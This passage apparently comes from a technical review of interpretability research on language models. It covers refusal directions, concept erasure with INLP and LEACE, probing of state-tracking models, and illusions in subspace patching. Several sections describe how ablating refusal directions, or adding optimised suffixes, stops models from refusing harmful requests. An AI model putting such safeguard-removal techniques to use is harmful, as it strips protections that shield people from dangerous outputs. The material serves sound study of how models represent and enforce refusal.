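In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for other directions by optimisation instead of averaging activations. They looked for vectors that would make refusal steadily more likely as more of the vector was added, and whose ablation would end refusals of harmful requests without changing answers to harmless ones.

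Across seven models, ablating the optimised directions stopped refusals about as effectively as ablating the difference-in-means direction, with smaller side effects. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating the difference-in-means direction lowered the TruthfulQA score by 8.0 points, compared with 4.4 for the optimised direction. On average across the models, the loss was 40% smaller with the optimised direction. Much of the damage from the original ablation therefore came from removing something that did not need to be removed to stop refusals.

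They then searched for whole regions of working directions. Given N orthogonal unit vectors b₁ to b_N, a concept cone contains every direction of the form

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ at least 0 and not all of them 0

All directions in the cone should have both properties. Wollschläger and colleagues tested each cone by ablating 256 directions sampled from it. They report cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. In cones with more dimensions, more of the sampled directions performed poorly, especially in small models. In Gemma 2 2B, performance fell markedly beyond four dimensions.

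A cone seems to show that a model has several refusal mechanisms, but a model that reads only one direction has a cone too. Suppose a model refuses when w·h exceeds 0.8, and a harmful prompt gives h = w, so the reading is 1. Choose the b vectors so that w lies in the middle of the cone:

w = (b₁ + … + b_N)/√N

Ablating a unit vector r lowers the reading to 1 − (r·w)². For every r in the cone, r·w is at least 1/√N, so the reading falls to 1 − 1/N or lower. This bound is 0.5 for two dimensions and 0.8 for five, so with up to five dimensions, ablating any direction in the cone stops the refusal. Adding any such direction also raises the reading, as the first property requires. With six dimensions, ablating one of the b vectors leaves a reading of 0.83, and the model still refuses. The limit of five follows from the threshold of 0.8, so its agreement with the real models is a coincidence. In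 this example the directions at the edges of the cone are the first to fail, and Wollschläger and colleagues saw the same tendency in their experiments.

### Orthogonal directions that affect each other

The vectors that span a cone are at right angles, but ablating one can still change how much later layers write along the others.

Wollschläger and colleagues compared the difference-in-means direction with an optimised refusal direction orthogonal to it. On 128 harmful prompts, they measured the cosine similarity between the last token's activation and each direction at every layer, with and without ablating the other direction. In later layers, ablating either direction reduced how closely the activation aligned with the other.

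They therefore proposed a stricter condition. Two directions λ and μ are representationally independent over a set of layers if, at every layer in the set,

cos(x, λ) = cos(x₋μ, λ) and cos(x, μ) = cos(x₋λ, μ)

Here x is the normal activation, and x₋μ is the activation at the same layer when μ is ablated there and in all earlier layers, so it includes effects that build up across layers.

Real directions can satisfy this only approximately, because an ablation also shortens the activation. If an activation of length 1 has coordinates of 0.6 along μ and 0.3 along an orthogonal direction λ, ablating μ reduces the length to 0.8. The cosine with λ then rises from 0.3 to 0.375, although the coordinate along λ is still 0.3. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for directions that kept such changes in cosine small.

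Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that were nearly independent of the difference-in-means direction and of one another. Ablating each one ended more refusals than ablating a random vector, although directions found later in the search had weaker effects. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions together ended more refusals, and ablating four or more ended more than ablating the difference-in-means direction did. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers together did not produce a similar improvement. They conclude that several distinct mechanisms produce refusal.

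The experiments do not establish that the directions work through separate mechanisms. Representational independence concerns how strongly the model expresses each direction, and two directions can pass this test even if the same later component reads both. In the one-reader example, ablating b₁ does not change the coordinate along b₂, yet both feed the same threshold. Joint ablation also works better in that example, because removing k of the N vectors lowers the reading to 1 − k/N. Wollschläger and colleagues also acknowledge that they optimised every direction towards the same target answers, which may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

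They also tested whether text alone can change the first independent direction. Suffixes optimised to reduce it did so and ended refusals 36% of the time, similar to the rate for ablating it. Because some prompts can change the direction, it is less likely that the ablation worked by switching on a dormant pathway that no ordinary input uses. But the search targeted this direction, so the result does not show that the model relies on it when handling normal requests.

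### Refusals that survive the ablation

Models refuse for many reasons besides harm. A request may be too incomplete to answer, need an ability the model lacks, or treat the model as a person. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, estimated a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters.

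In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between these directions ranged from −0.06 to 0.92 and were typically 0.4 to 0.6. Repeated estimates for the same category had average cosines of about 0.96 or more, so sampling noise does not explain the differences between categories.

The typical cosine of 0.4 to 0.6 between two categories' directions is weak evidence that they share a refusal component. For ten of the 11 categories, Joad and colleagues drew the harmless prompts from the same pool, so those directions all start from about the same point. If the average activations for two unrelated categories and for the harmless pool are equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, and the two directions are 60° apart with a cosine of 0.5.

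Ablation gives more direct evidence. Joad and colleagues ablated one direction derived from safety refusals, then tested Gemma on 47 prompts per category, all of which it had refused before the ablation. It now refused none of the requests involving hate speech, crime or inappropriate topics, and 6% of those for professional advice. But it still refused 34% of the incomplete requests and 45% each of the unanswerable questions, unsupported tasks and requests that treat the model as human. They reused these prompts for Llama and Qwen without checking that those models had originally refused them, so only the Gemma results compare refusal before and after ablation.

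These remaining refusals contradict the claim that refusal in general requires the safety direction. Ablating the direction also eliminated more than half of Gemma's refusals in categories unrelated to harm. The direction must therefore carry something broader than safety, or ablating it must disturb something broader, even though the prompts used to find it were about safety.

The same experiments show that a direction can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary for it. At high strength, steering Gemma along any of the 11 category directions made it refuse at least 92% of the prompts it should refuse, but also nearly all the harmless ones. When Joad and colleagues instead ablated the category directions, on 227 prompts that Gemma had refused, each ablation ended between 0% and 14.1% of the refusals. Steering along the direction for professional advice made Gemma refuse everything,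 but ablating the direction for that category ended no refusals.

Small changes in how a direction is estimated can greatly change the effect of ablating it. Joad and colleagues estimated two directions for Gemma from the same safety data set, using 64 prompts for each but selecting them by different rules. Ablating the first direction ended 1.8% of refusals in the pool, and ablating the second ended 75.8%. Someone who had tried only the first would have concluded that Gemma's refusals do not depend on a safety direction.

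This sensitivity also affects Joad and colleagues' case for a shared core of refusal. According to the main text, a direction estimated from all 11 categories combined ended 69.5% of refusals in Llama, 81.1% in Gemma and 87.1% in Qwen. In the appendix, however, the Llama and Gemma figures come from the best of five draws from a filtered mixture, and the Qwen figure comes from a direction estimated from the safety data set alone. Directions estimated from an unfiltered, even mixture ended an average of 37.9% of refusals in Llama, 45.8% in Gemma and 35.0% in Qwen, where the five draws ranged from 16.8% to 63.8%. These results still suggest that the categories share something, but the even mixture captures much less of it than the main text implies. Joad and colleagues say they intervened to test whether the directions are relevant "rather than to establish causal mediation".

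### How many dimensions refusal needs

If removing one direction leaves some refusals in place, removing several at once might eliminate them. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) defines a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that gives reliable control over it. Each added direction should strengthen both steering and ablation until that number is reached, after which more directions should add little.

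They tested sets of one, two, three and five directions in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, and built each set with three standard methods for summarising data. An ablation counted as a success only if the model stopped refusing and still wrote coherent text. For each answer, let M = 1 if it is a refusal and Q = 1 if it is coherent. The score is the average of

(1 − M) × Q

A model that stops refusing because it produces nonsense therefore earns no credit.

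For refusals of harmful requests, one direction was enough in both models, and further directions added little. But different methods found different directions that worked about equally well, three in Qwen and two in Llama. "One-dimensional" here therefore means that a single direction suffices, even if several different directions would each do. The same is true in the one-reader example, where ablating any of many directions stops the refusal, but once w has been ablated, ablating the others has no further effect.

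Wang and colleagues also instructed each model to decline every request, including harmless ones such as explaining the difference between nuclear fission and fusion. Ablating the directions for safety refusals had little effect on these instructed refusals. Like the leftover refusals in Gemma, this shows that a model can refuse without the direction on which its safety refusals appear to depend.

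Directions estimated from refusals of harmless requests did no better. Even removing five of them did not stop Llama from refusing. In Qwen, removing them changed the refusals but made the answers much less coherent. Wang and colleagues infer that this kind of refusal has a more complex geometry.

Wang and colleagues' design leaves other explanations open. They took the safety directions from the last token of the prompt, but the general ones from the last token of a finished answer. Ye and colleagues found that the choice of activation source can strongly affect how well a direction works. Wang and colleagues also ablated only in the middle third of the layers, so later layers could have written the removed components back. These sets of five directions failed, but a better estimate of one direction might still succeed.

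### Detecting, steering and removing

A small independent study from April 2026 compared three uses of a direction: detecting a behaviour, steering it and removing it by ablation. It covered four model families and two behaviours: refusal and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The researcher estimated each direction both as a difference in means and with logistic regression. Steering worked for all of them, but ablation did not, as the results for three of the families show:

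| Model and behaviour | Ablating the difference in means | Ablating the regression direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | Less refusal | Less refusal |
| Gemma-2, refusal | 3 points more refusal | Less refusal |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | Less sycophancy | No clear effect |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | No reduction | No reduction at three of four checkpoints |

The researcher reports that every direction also detected its behaviour well, scoring at least 0.91 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study's results contradict this for the difference-in-means direction in Mistral, which scored 0.49 and so failed at detection as well as removal.

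The proposed explanation is that a difference in means can pick up a confound along with the feature the model uses. To reduce this problem, the researcher used a step called whitening, which removes the direction along which activations vary most within each group, and then estimated the difference again. In Gemma-2, the whitened direction had a cosine of 0.54 with the plain one. Ablating the whitened direction lowered the refusal rate by 17 points, whereas ablating the plain one had raised it by 3.

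This is useful evidence that detecting and steering a behaviour with a direction does not show that the behaviour requires it. But the study also treats a successful ablation as proof that the model uses the direction, which is too strong. In the crossbow example, ablating the direction for harmful intent stopped a refusal that depended entirely on the topic, so that direction would pass the study's test. Whitening removes one source of confusion, but it cannot guarantee that the remaining direction contains only the intended feature. The 17-point fall also leaves the remaining refusals unexplained.

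A failed ablation is not conclusive either. The 3-point rise is evidence against only one estimate of the refusal direction in Gemma-2, and the whitened estimate was better. As the researcher acknowledges, later components can also rebuild a signal after it is ablated.

The study proposes a rule for choosing between the plain and whitened directions, based on the cosine between them. Across 22 tests, the rule selected a working direction in all 17 cases where one was available and flagged the other five. But the researcher set the threshold using the same tests, so this success is weak evidence of how the rule would perform on new models or behaviours.

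### Necessity and the word "single"

Whether a second effective direction undermines the first depends on how the model combines them. Suppose a harmful prompt has a coordinate of 1 along each of two orthogonal directions, a and c. The table compares the model introduced earlier, which adds the two coordinates together, with one that checks them separately:

| Ablated direction | Refuses if the coordinates add up to more than 1.5 | Refuses if either coordinate exceeds 0.8 |
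|---|---|---|
| None | Refuses | Refuses |
| a | Answers | Refuses |
| c | Answers | Refuses |
| a and c | Answers | Answers |

Refusal in the first model requires direction a, whether or not a researcher also finds direction c. In the second model, neither direction is necessary, because each can produce a refusal without the other.

The cones found by Wollschläger and colleagues resemble the first model, because ablating any one of many directions ends refusals. They are evidence against there being only one such direction, but not against necessity. The one-reader example allows an even weaker conclusion, that the model uses only one direction and ablating the others works because they overlap with it.

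The evidence against necessity is that some refusals continue after an ablation. These include most of Llama-2's safe responses under its default system prompt, more than a third of Gemma's refusals of incomplete requests, and refusals given when the model is instructed to decline everything. They are consistent with the narrower claim that many refusals of plainly harmful requests depend on the direction Arditi and colleagues found, or on something that overlaps with it.

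The surviving refusals also do not show that the model did not use the ablated direction on those prompts. In the second model, direction a is active and would produce a refusal by itself, but ablating it changes nothing because c is enough to produce the refusal. Ablating one direction at a time cannot distinguish this model from one that uses neither direction. Distinguishing them requires ablating both directions together, which a researcher can do only after finding c.

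## State tracking and arithmetic: information that survives ablation

When a model stores the same signal in several places, a researcher has to find all the copies before ablating them together. One systematic way is to train a probe, remove what it uses, and repeat until a new probe fails. Jiang applied this method to models that track a running state, such as the number of open brackets, and compared it with ablating a single probe's direction. Ablating the single direction left almost all the information in place.

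### Removing a label with repeated probes

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced the repeated method as iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict a label from the activations.
2. Project out the probe's direction, so that this probe now gives every activation the same score. If the label has more than two values, the probe has several directions, and this step removes them all.
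3. Train a new probe on what is left and project out its direction too.
4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.

Each new direction is at right angles to the earlier ones. With a two-valued label, n rounds therefore remove an n-dimensional subspace.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on word embeddings, which are vectors that represent single words. Before INLP, a linear classifier could separate male-associated words from female-associated words with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3%, which is about chance. A small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%, which means that much of the gender information had survived in a form that linear classifiers could not use.

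One round of ablation may not remove all the information a linear probe can use to predict a label. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, each higher by 1 on average when the label y is 1 than when it is 0. Each also contains independent noise, with a variance of 1 in the first number and 4 in the second. The best linear probe gives the first number four times as much weight as the second, so its direction is (4, 1)/√17. Ablating that direction leaves only the coordinate along (1, −4)/√17. The averages for the two labels still differ by 3/√17, or about 0.73, along that coordinate, and a new probe can use this difference to predict y.

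*LEACE* (2023) proves that a linear probe trained in the usual way, by minimising a convex loss, can do no better than a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every value of the label. In the example, the averages differ by (1, 1), so ablating (1, 1)/√2 removes the difference in one step. A label with k values requires ablating at most k − 1 directions. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) had already found that one projection of this kind hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changed the rest of the space less.

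For a two-valued label, ablating the difference-in-means direction therefore passes the refit check automatically, provided the check uses the same layer, token position and kind of prompt. Ablating a direction estimated with a probe, the other common method, usually does not pass the check.

*LEACE* also derives the eraser that changes the activations least:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation, W rescales the activations to vary equally in every direction, P projects onto the directions linked to the label, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. In the two-number example, let d₁ and d₂ be the left and right numbers minus their averages. LEACE subtracts 0.8d₁ + 0.2d₂ from both numbers, whereas ablation around the mean subtracts 0.5d₁ + 0.5d₂. Both methods give the two labels the same average activation, but if the labels are equally common, the mean squared change is 2.1 for LEACE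 and 3.0 for ablation. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that ablation is a special case of LEACE when the activations have a mean of zero and vary equally in every direction.

Equal averages over a whole data set can hide differences within groups. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that gender may be unreadable when all professions are pooled but still readable among nurses. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) therefore distinguishes erasing a label overall from erasing it separately within each group.

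### Testing whether a model uses the label

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a model uses a property by erasing the property with INLP and measuring the change in the model's behaviour. The study removed grammatical properties from the final activations of BERT, a language model that predicts words from the surrounding text.

One control removed the same number of random directions. The other gave the erased label back as an extra input and retrained the final word-prediction stage. If this restored the accuracy, the loss of the label was enough to explain the damage. The table shows the percentage of words BERT predicted correctly when the input contained the word itself, which was about 94% without any intervention.

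| Property removed | Directions removed | After removal | After removing random directions | After giving the label back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (coarse) | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |

The results for part of speech are good evidence that the model uses it. Removing random directions reduced accuracy much less, and giving the label back restored it. Values above 94% partly reflect the retraining, which added 3 to 4 points by itself. In a second experiment, which hid the word from the model, accuracy on conjunctions fell from 78.0% to 4.3%, while accuracy on nouns fell only from 42.9% to 34.3%. The model replaced "and", "of" and "a" with words such as "rotate", "say" and "final", as we would expect if it had lost information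 about grammatical categories.

The result for grammatical relations is much harder to interpret because BERT's activations have 768 entries, so removing any 738 directions destroys nearly everything. A probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, but removing that information did not hurt word prediction, so it was readable at that layer without being useful there.

Elazar and colleagues also found that later layers can make an erased property readable again. In tests where the input contained the word itself, they removed part-of-speech information at each of the first seven layers in turn, and probes on the following layers lost only 5.7 to 12.7 points of accuracy. The later layers may have converted a nonlinear trace into a linear one, or used information from the special marker tokens, which the intervention did not edit. An erasure that passes the refit check at one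 layer may therefore leave the information available to the rest of the model.

*LEACE* repeated the part-of-speech experiment with an eraser that removed only 17 dimensions from BERT's activations. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and a probe could still predict part of speech better than chance. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, but LEACE did the most at layer 11. Elazar and colleagues had also found the largest effect at layer 11, after subtracting the damage caused by removing random directions. INLP's peak at layer 6 may therefore reflect the number of dimensions removed more than the model's use of part-of-speech information.

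*LEACE* also erased part-of-speech information at every layer of larger models. In LLaMA 7B, this raised prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random subspaces left it at 0.69. An older method raised the error to 3.24. Both methods remove all linear information about the label, so much of the damage from the older one must have come from disturbing other features.

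### Tasks where the answer must be present

Jiang used three tasks in which a model reads a sequence and gives an answer after every token:

- **Parity.** The model reads 0s and 1s and reports whether the number of 1s so far is odd. For 1, 0, 1, 1 the answers are odd, odd, even, odd.
- **Permutation.** Each token either swaps two of three objects or rotates all three. The model reports which of the six possible arrangements they are now in.
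- **Brackets.** The model reads two types of bracket and reports how many are open, up to ten.

Jiang trained five kinds of four-layer model, with 128-entry activations, on each task, four times each from different random starting points. The five were a transformer, two state-space models (Mamba and Mamba-2) and two recurrent networks (LSTM and GRU). All but the transformer carry a running state from token to token. Jiang also fine-tuned two larger pretrained models, the transformer Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, whose activations have 768 entries.

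State tracking and arithmetic are useful for testing ablation because the probe's label is also the correct answer. As *LEACE* points out, a model's output cannot contain more information about a label than its internal states do. If a model reports parity correctly, its last-layer activation at that token must therefore contain the parity in some form. Any conclusion that the model does not need this information must be wrong, whereas researchers can rarely rule out such a conclusion for a behaviour such as refusal.

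### A new probe recovers

For the refit check, Jiang ablated a probe's direction and trained a new probe at the same layer. In the bracket transformer's first layer, both the original and new probes had an accuracy of 1.000. In the last layer of Mamba trained on parity, the accuracy was 0.987 before ablation and 0.988 after. In 58 of the 60 trained models, removing one direction changed the accuracy of a new probe by no more than 0.02. The two exceptions were both Mamba models trained on parity, and the accuracy changed substantially in only one of them. Removing every direction used by a multi-class probe gave the same result.

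The effect on the models' own answers varied with the task. Jiang reports that ablating a single direction removed between 0 and 4.9% of the models' accuracy above chance on parity and permutation, and close to a third on brackets. However, an appendix gives much larger losses for parity, 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer. The discrepancy is unexplained, so the size of the contrast between tasks is uncertain.

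In Jiang's example, the activation h = (y, y) holds the label twice. It can produce either pattern, depending on whether the model uses the ablated copy. A second round of INLP would remove the remaining copy, and ablating the difference-in-means direction, (1, 1)/√2, would remove both at once. Jiang's title describes single-direction ablation in general as unfit for testing necessity, but the experiments tested directions that probes found. Because parity has only two answers, ablating one well-chosen direction would have hidden the label from every linear probe at that layer.

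A small drop can also result from how a researcher calculates the direction. Jiang divided each activation entry by its standard deviation σ before training the probes, then divided the probes' weights by σ so that they applied to the original activations. Suppose a probe gives equal weight to two entries whose standard deviations are 10 and 0.1. After conversion, the weights are 0.1 and 10, so the direction lies almost entirely along the entry that barely varies, and ablating it changes very little. In pretrained Mamba on parity, the probe's direction carried no more of the activation's variation than a random direction did, so the 0.02% drop there gives no evidence about what the model needs.

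The choice of layer can matter as much. On the bracket task, probes were perfect at several layers, and the "best" layer for Mamba was the third in two training runs and the fourth in the other two. Ablation at the third layer reduced above-chance accuracy by 12 to 14%, but ablation at the fourth did not reduce it.

### Removing the whole subspace

Jiang then used INLP to remove up to 100 directions from the small models, and compared the damage with that from random subspaces of equal dimension. The measure was the relative drop:

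(accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

Chance accuracy is 50% for parity, 17% for permutation and 9% for brackets. A parity model that falls from 100% to 52% loses 48 of its 50 points above chance, a relative drop of 0.96. The table gives averages over four training runs for some models.

| Task and model | New probe's accuracy after erasure | Relative drop, erased subspace | Relative drop, random subspace |
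|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, transformer | 0.656 | 0.945 | 0.001 |
| Parity, Mamba | 0.512 | 0.464 | 0.000 |
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 0.517 | 0.972 | 0.000 |
| Parity, LSTM | 0.859 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| Permutation, transformer | 0.194 | 0.968 | 0.039 |
| Permutation, Mamba-2 | 0.184 | 0.981 | 0.021 |
| Brackets, transformer | 0.314 | 0.932 | 0.586 |
| Brackets, LSTM | 0.422 | 0.857 | 0.631 |

In nine of the ten combinations of model and task for parity and permutation, the relative drop was between 0.78 and 0.98. Random subspaces produced drops of 0.000 to 0.039. The models therefore did depend on the information the probes read, and the small losses from single-direction ablation were misleading.

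The clearest cases are the two Mamba-2 models, in which new probes fell almost to chance. In seven of the ten combinations, some or all runs reached the limit of 100 directions before new probes fell that far. For example, after the erasure for parity in the LSTM, a new probe still had an accuracy of 0.859, keeping about 72% of its advantage over guessing, while the model lost 96.5% of its own advantage. This erasure fails the refit check, so by Jiang's standard the model's loss of accuracy does not show that the LSTM needs the label.

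INLP also removed more directions than necessary. It removed between 66 and 100 on average, although erasing parity from linear probes takes at most one and erasing the permutation takes at most five. Removing random subspaces of equal dimension shows that the number of directions alone does not explain the damage. Side effects are still possible, because probes tend to find directions that hold more of the activation than random ones do. Jiang used variance-matched controls for single directions, and those controls did almost no damage, but he did not match variance for these subspaces. Repeating the test with LEACE would leave much less room for side effects.

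In one of the four Mamba models trained on parity, INLP erased linearly readable parity from a layer by removing only 23 directions. A new probe then had an accuracy of 0.514, close to chance, but the model answered as well as before. If the model needed linearly readable parity at that layer, it should have failed.

The model still reported parity after the erasure, so it must still have had that information. The erased layer was the last of four, leaving only the output stage after it. A purely linear output stage could not have recovered parity, but one with a normalisation step might have. Suppose the activation is (3, 4) or (3, −4) equally often when the count is odd, and (3, 0) when it is even. The average is (3, 0) in both cases, so a standard linear probe does no better than guessing. Dividing each activation by its length gives (0.6, ±0.8) for odd counts and (1, 0) for even ones,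 so the first coordinate now distinguishes them. Whether this happened in Jiang's model is unknown, but the run shows that INLP, like single-direction ablation, can make necessary information look unnecessary.

**Brackets.** INLP reached the 100-direction limit in all the bracket models. Removing any 100 of the 128 dimensions is destructive, and random subspaces of that size caused relative drops of 0.31 to 0.64. Jiang therefore also compared INLP's subspace with a random one after removing only 32 directions. In the transformer, the relative drop was 0.829 for INLP's subspace and 0.038 for the random one. The two Mamba models had drops of 0.56 and 0.67, against random drops of about 0.03 or less. The evidence is weaker for the LSTM (0.571 against 0.281) and the GRU (0.726 against 0.140). A new probe might still have read the label after 32 directions were removed, so these figures show that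 INLP's directions matter more than random ones, but not that the model fails once the label is gone.

Erasing parity from the pretrained models, with a limit of 256 directions, caused average relative drops of 0.713 in Pythia and 0.886 in Mamba. Erasing random subspaces caused drops of 0.024 and 0.013. On brackets, erasing random subspaces in Pythia caused a drop of 0.418. A new probe fell to chance in only 4 of the 16 runs across both tasks. Jiang therefore treats the drops as lower bounds on the effect of a complete erasure. Some of the damage may come from disturbing other features, so the drops are not lower bounds on the effect of losing the label alone.

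### What a recovered probe rules out

The new probe in a refit check can adapt its weights to whatever information is left, whereas the weights of the model's later layers stay fixed. If the new probe recovers the information, the ablation did not remove it, but the model may still use the ablated coordinate.

In Jiang's bracket models, ablating the probe's direction reduced accuracy by close to a third. Ablating random directions that carried about as much variation caused relative drops of at most 0.004. This is good evidence that later layers use something along the probe's direction, which is one of the meanings of "requires" described earlier. However, a new probe could still read the label perfectly after the ablation, so the result is no evidence that the models would fail without the label itself.

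An ablation that has no effect is weaker evidence that the model doesn't use the direction, because another signal may be enough by itself, as with the refusals that survive an ablation. In pretrained Mamba, for example, ablating a single probe direction had almost no effect on parity at any layer. Yet when Jiang copied the whole activation at one token from one parity sequence into another, at the second-to-last layer, this restored 97.5% of the difference in the correct answer's logit.

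Jiang's method also has INLP's main limitation, because it removes only what linear probes can read. In Jiang's comparison, small nonlinear networks were at most 0.75 points more accurate than linear probes at the main layers. But this comparison used activations from before any erasure, when the linear probes already scored above 99%, so the networks could hardly do better. A better test would train the nonlinear network on the erased activations, as Ravfogel and colleagues did when they recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. Even if that network failed, another kind might succeed. *LEACE* conjectures that, unless researchers know in detail how the data arose, no practical method can block every nonlinear probe without destroying other information.

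### A "truth" subspace that held the model's own verdict

Jiang's models usually answered correctly, so the true label and the model's answer were nearly interchangeable. On tasks where a model often makes mistakes, the two often differ, and a direction named after one may encode the other instead.

*Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* (ICML 2026) found this in three instruction-tuned language models judging whether calculations were correct. It used distributed alignment search, a method from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). The method copies, from one prompt's run into another's, the part of an activation that lies in some subspace. It adjusts the subspace by gradient descent until the copy changes the output the way changing a chosen variable should.

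The search found an "arithmetic truth" subspace that could be used to correct the model's wrong verdicts. But on new examples, a probe trained to predict the correct verdict from this subspace performed at chance, while one trained to predict the model's own verdict was perfect. The subspace therefore held the verdict the model was about to give, whether or not that verdict was correct.

Correcting wrong verdicts could not have revealed this, because with only two possible verdicts, reversing a wrong one always gives the right one. A subspace that holds the model's verdict therefore has the same effect as one that holds the truth. Ordinary probe accuracy can mislead in the same way. If a model judges 90 of 100 calculations correctly, a probe that reads only the model's verdict will match the truth in 90 cases. The two probes could differ as much as they did only because the model's verdicts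 on the new examples were nearly unrelated to the truth.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes could read factual truth early in a model, whereas arithmetic truth emerged gradually through the late layers. Asking the model to assess correctness also changed the directions the probes learned. A "truth" direction estimated from one layer and one kind of prompt may therefore represent something else at another layer or with another kind of prompt.

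The arithmetic models did not always need the subspace either. Prompting them to reason step by step corrected their mistakes, and *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* reports that it did so by bypassing the subspace. A researcher who clamped the subspace only while the models answered directly might see their verdicts change and wrongly conclude that checking arithmetic requires it.

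## Indirect object identification: unused pathways and compensation

Distributed alignment search, the method that found the arithmetic "truth" subspace, can find a direction that changes the model's behaviour as intended even though the model does not use that direction on ordinary prompts. The best-studied example comes from indirect object identification, the name-completion task on which Li and Janson tested optimal ablation. Work on this task has also revealed the opposite error, in which ablating a component has little effect even though the model uses it.

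### The task and its score

In indirect object identification, a model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the name that appears only once. Researchers score the model by the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the repeated name. GPT-2 small averages about 3.5, which makes the right name about e^3.5 ≈ 33 times as likely as the repeated one.

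*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) starts from the account of indirect object identification in GPT-2 small given in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). According to that account, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 detect whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. They write a signal at the last token that directs later heads' attention away from that position. Heads called name movers then attend to the other name and copy it to the last token. The MLP block in layer 8 is between these two groups of heads but contributes very little.

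Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. To copy only the part along a unit vector v, a researcher replaces the activation b with

b + (v·a − v·b)v

where a is the activation from the other run. This is a clamp whose value, v·a, comes from a matched prompt. Makelov and colleagues used pairs of prompts that differ only in the order of the names, "Mary and John" or "John and Mary", while John remains the repeated name. Copying the position signal between them should turn the name movers towards the wrong name. The effect of a patch is the percentage by which the logit difference falls. At 100% the model is indifferent on average, and above 100% it prefers the wrong name. A negative value means that the patch made it more confident in the right one.

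### A working direction made of two unused parts

The hidden activation of an MLP block in GPT-2 small has 3,072 entries, which a matrix maps to the 768 entries of the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation, three-quarters of the total, therefore have no effect on the rest of the model. A direction within these dimensions is causally disconnected, meaning that changing its coordinate does not affect later computation, even though the coordinate may differ between prompts. A direction is dormant if changing its coordinate would alter the output but the coordinate is about the same on every ordinary prompt.

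Take an activation with two entries, the first along a disconnected direction and the second along a dormant one. The disconnected entry is 1 or −1, depending on the order of the names, and the dormant entry is always 0. The output depends only on the dormant entry, so this activation does not influence the answer on ordinary prompts. Now let v = (1, 1)/√2 and patch from (1, 0) into (−1, 0):

- The coordinates along v are 1/√2 and −1/√2, which differ by √2.
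- The patch therefore adds √2 × v = (1, 1).
- The result is (0, 1).

The patch along v moves the dormant entry from 0 to 1, so the output changes. Copying either entry alone would not change the output, because the output ignores the disconnected entry and the dormant entry is the same in both runs. Copying the whole activation would not change it either, since that gives (1, 0), which leaves the dormant entry at 0. The patch works only because it turns a difference in the disconnected entry into a change in the dormant one.

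Ablation has the same problem. Ablating v turns (−1, 0) into (−0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5). A researcher who saw the behaviour change could conclude that it requires v, even though the model had used neither part of v.

### The experiment in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find one direction in the layer-8 MLP activation and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They tested both on sentences with new names, objects and templates.

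| Part copied from the other prompt | Fall in logit difference | Model chooses the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Learned MLP direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Learned residual direction, part that name movers cannot read removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

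The learned MLP direction cut the logit difference by 46.7%, while copying the whole MLP activation, which contains that direction, raised it by 8%. The disconnected part of the direction cannot affect the output by itself, but removing it reduced the effect from 46.7% to 13.5%. The effect did not fall to zero, so the other part was not completely dormant. The disconnected part had a length of 0.65 and the other part 0.75, close to the equal mixture in the two-entry example.

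When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and searched again, they found a direction with an even stronger effect. This is good evidence that the effect does not depend on anything the MLP learned about names.

The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect in the same test, and Makelov and colleagues accept it as faithful to the model's computation. They recommend searching in the residual stream because everything earlier layers contribute at a token passes through it. They also found no subspace there that leaves all later components unaffected. Most of the refusal directions discussed earlier come from the residual stream, so this form of the illusion is less of a concern for them.

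Makelov and colleagues also studied ROME, a method that edits a fact, such as the city where a landmark stands, by slightly changing one MLP's output weights. In GPT2-XL, they approximated these edits by subtracting (v·h)v from the MLP's hidden activation h, which is ablation except that v need not have length one. The subtraction closely matched ROME from layer 20 to layer 35. Without the disconnected part of v, it produced less than 0.1% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability. An edit to a layer can therefore change the model's answer whether or not that layer stores the fact, which may explain why earlier researchers could edit facts in layers that did not seem to hold them.

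### Whether the pathway is an illusion

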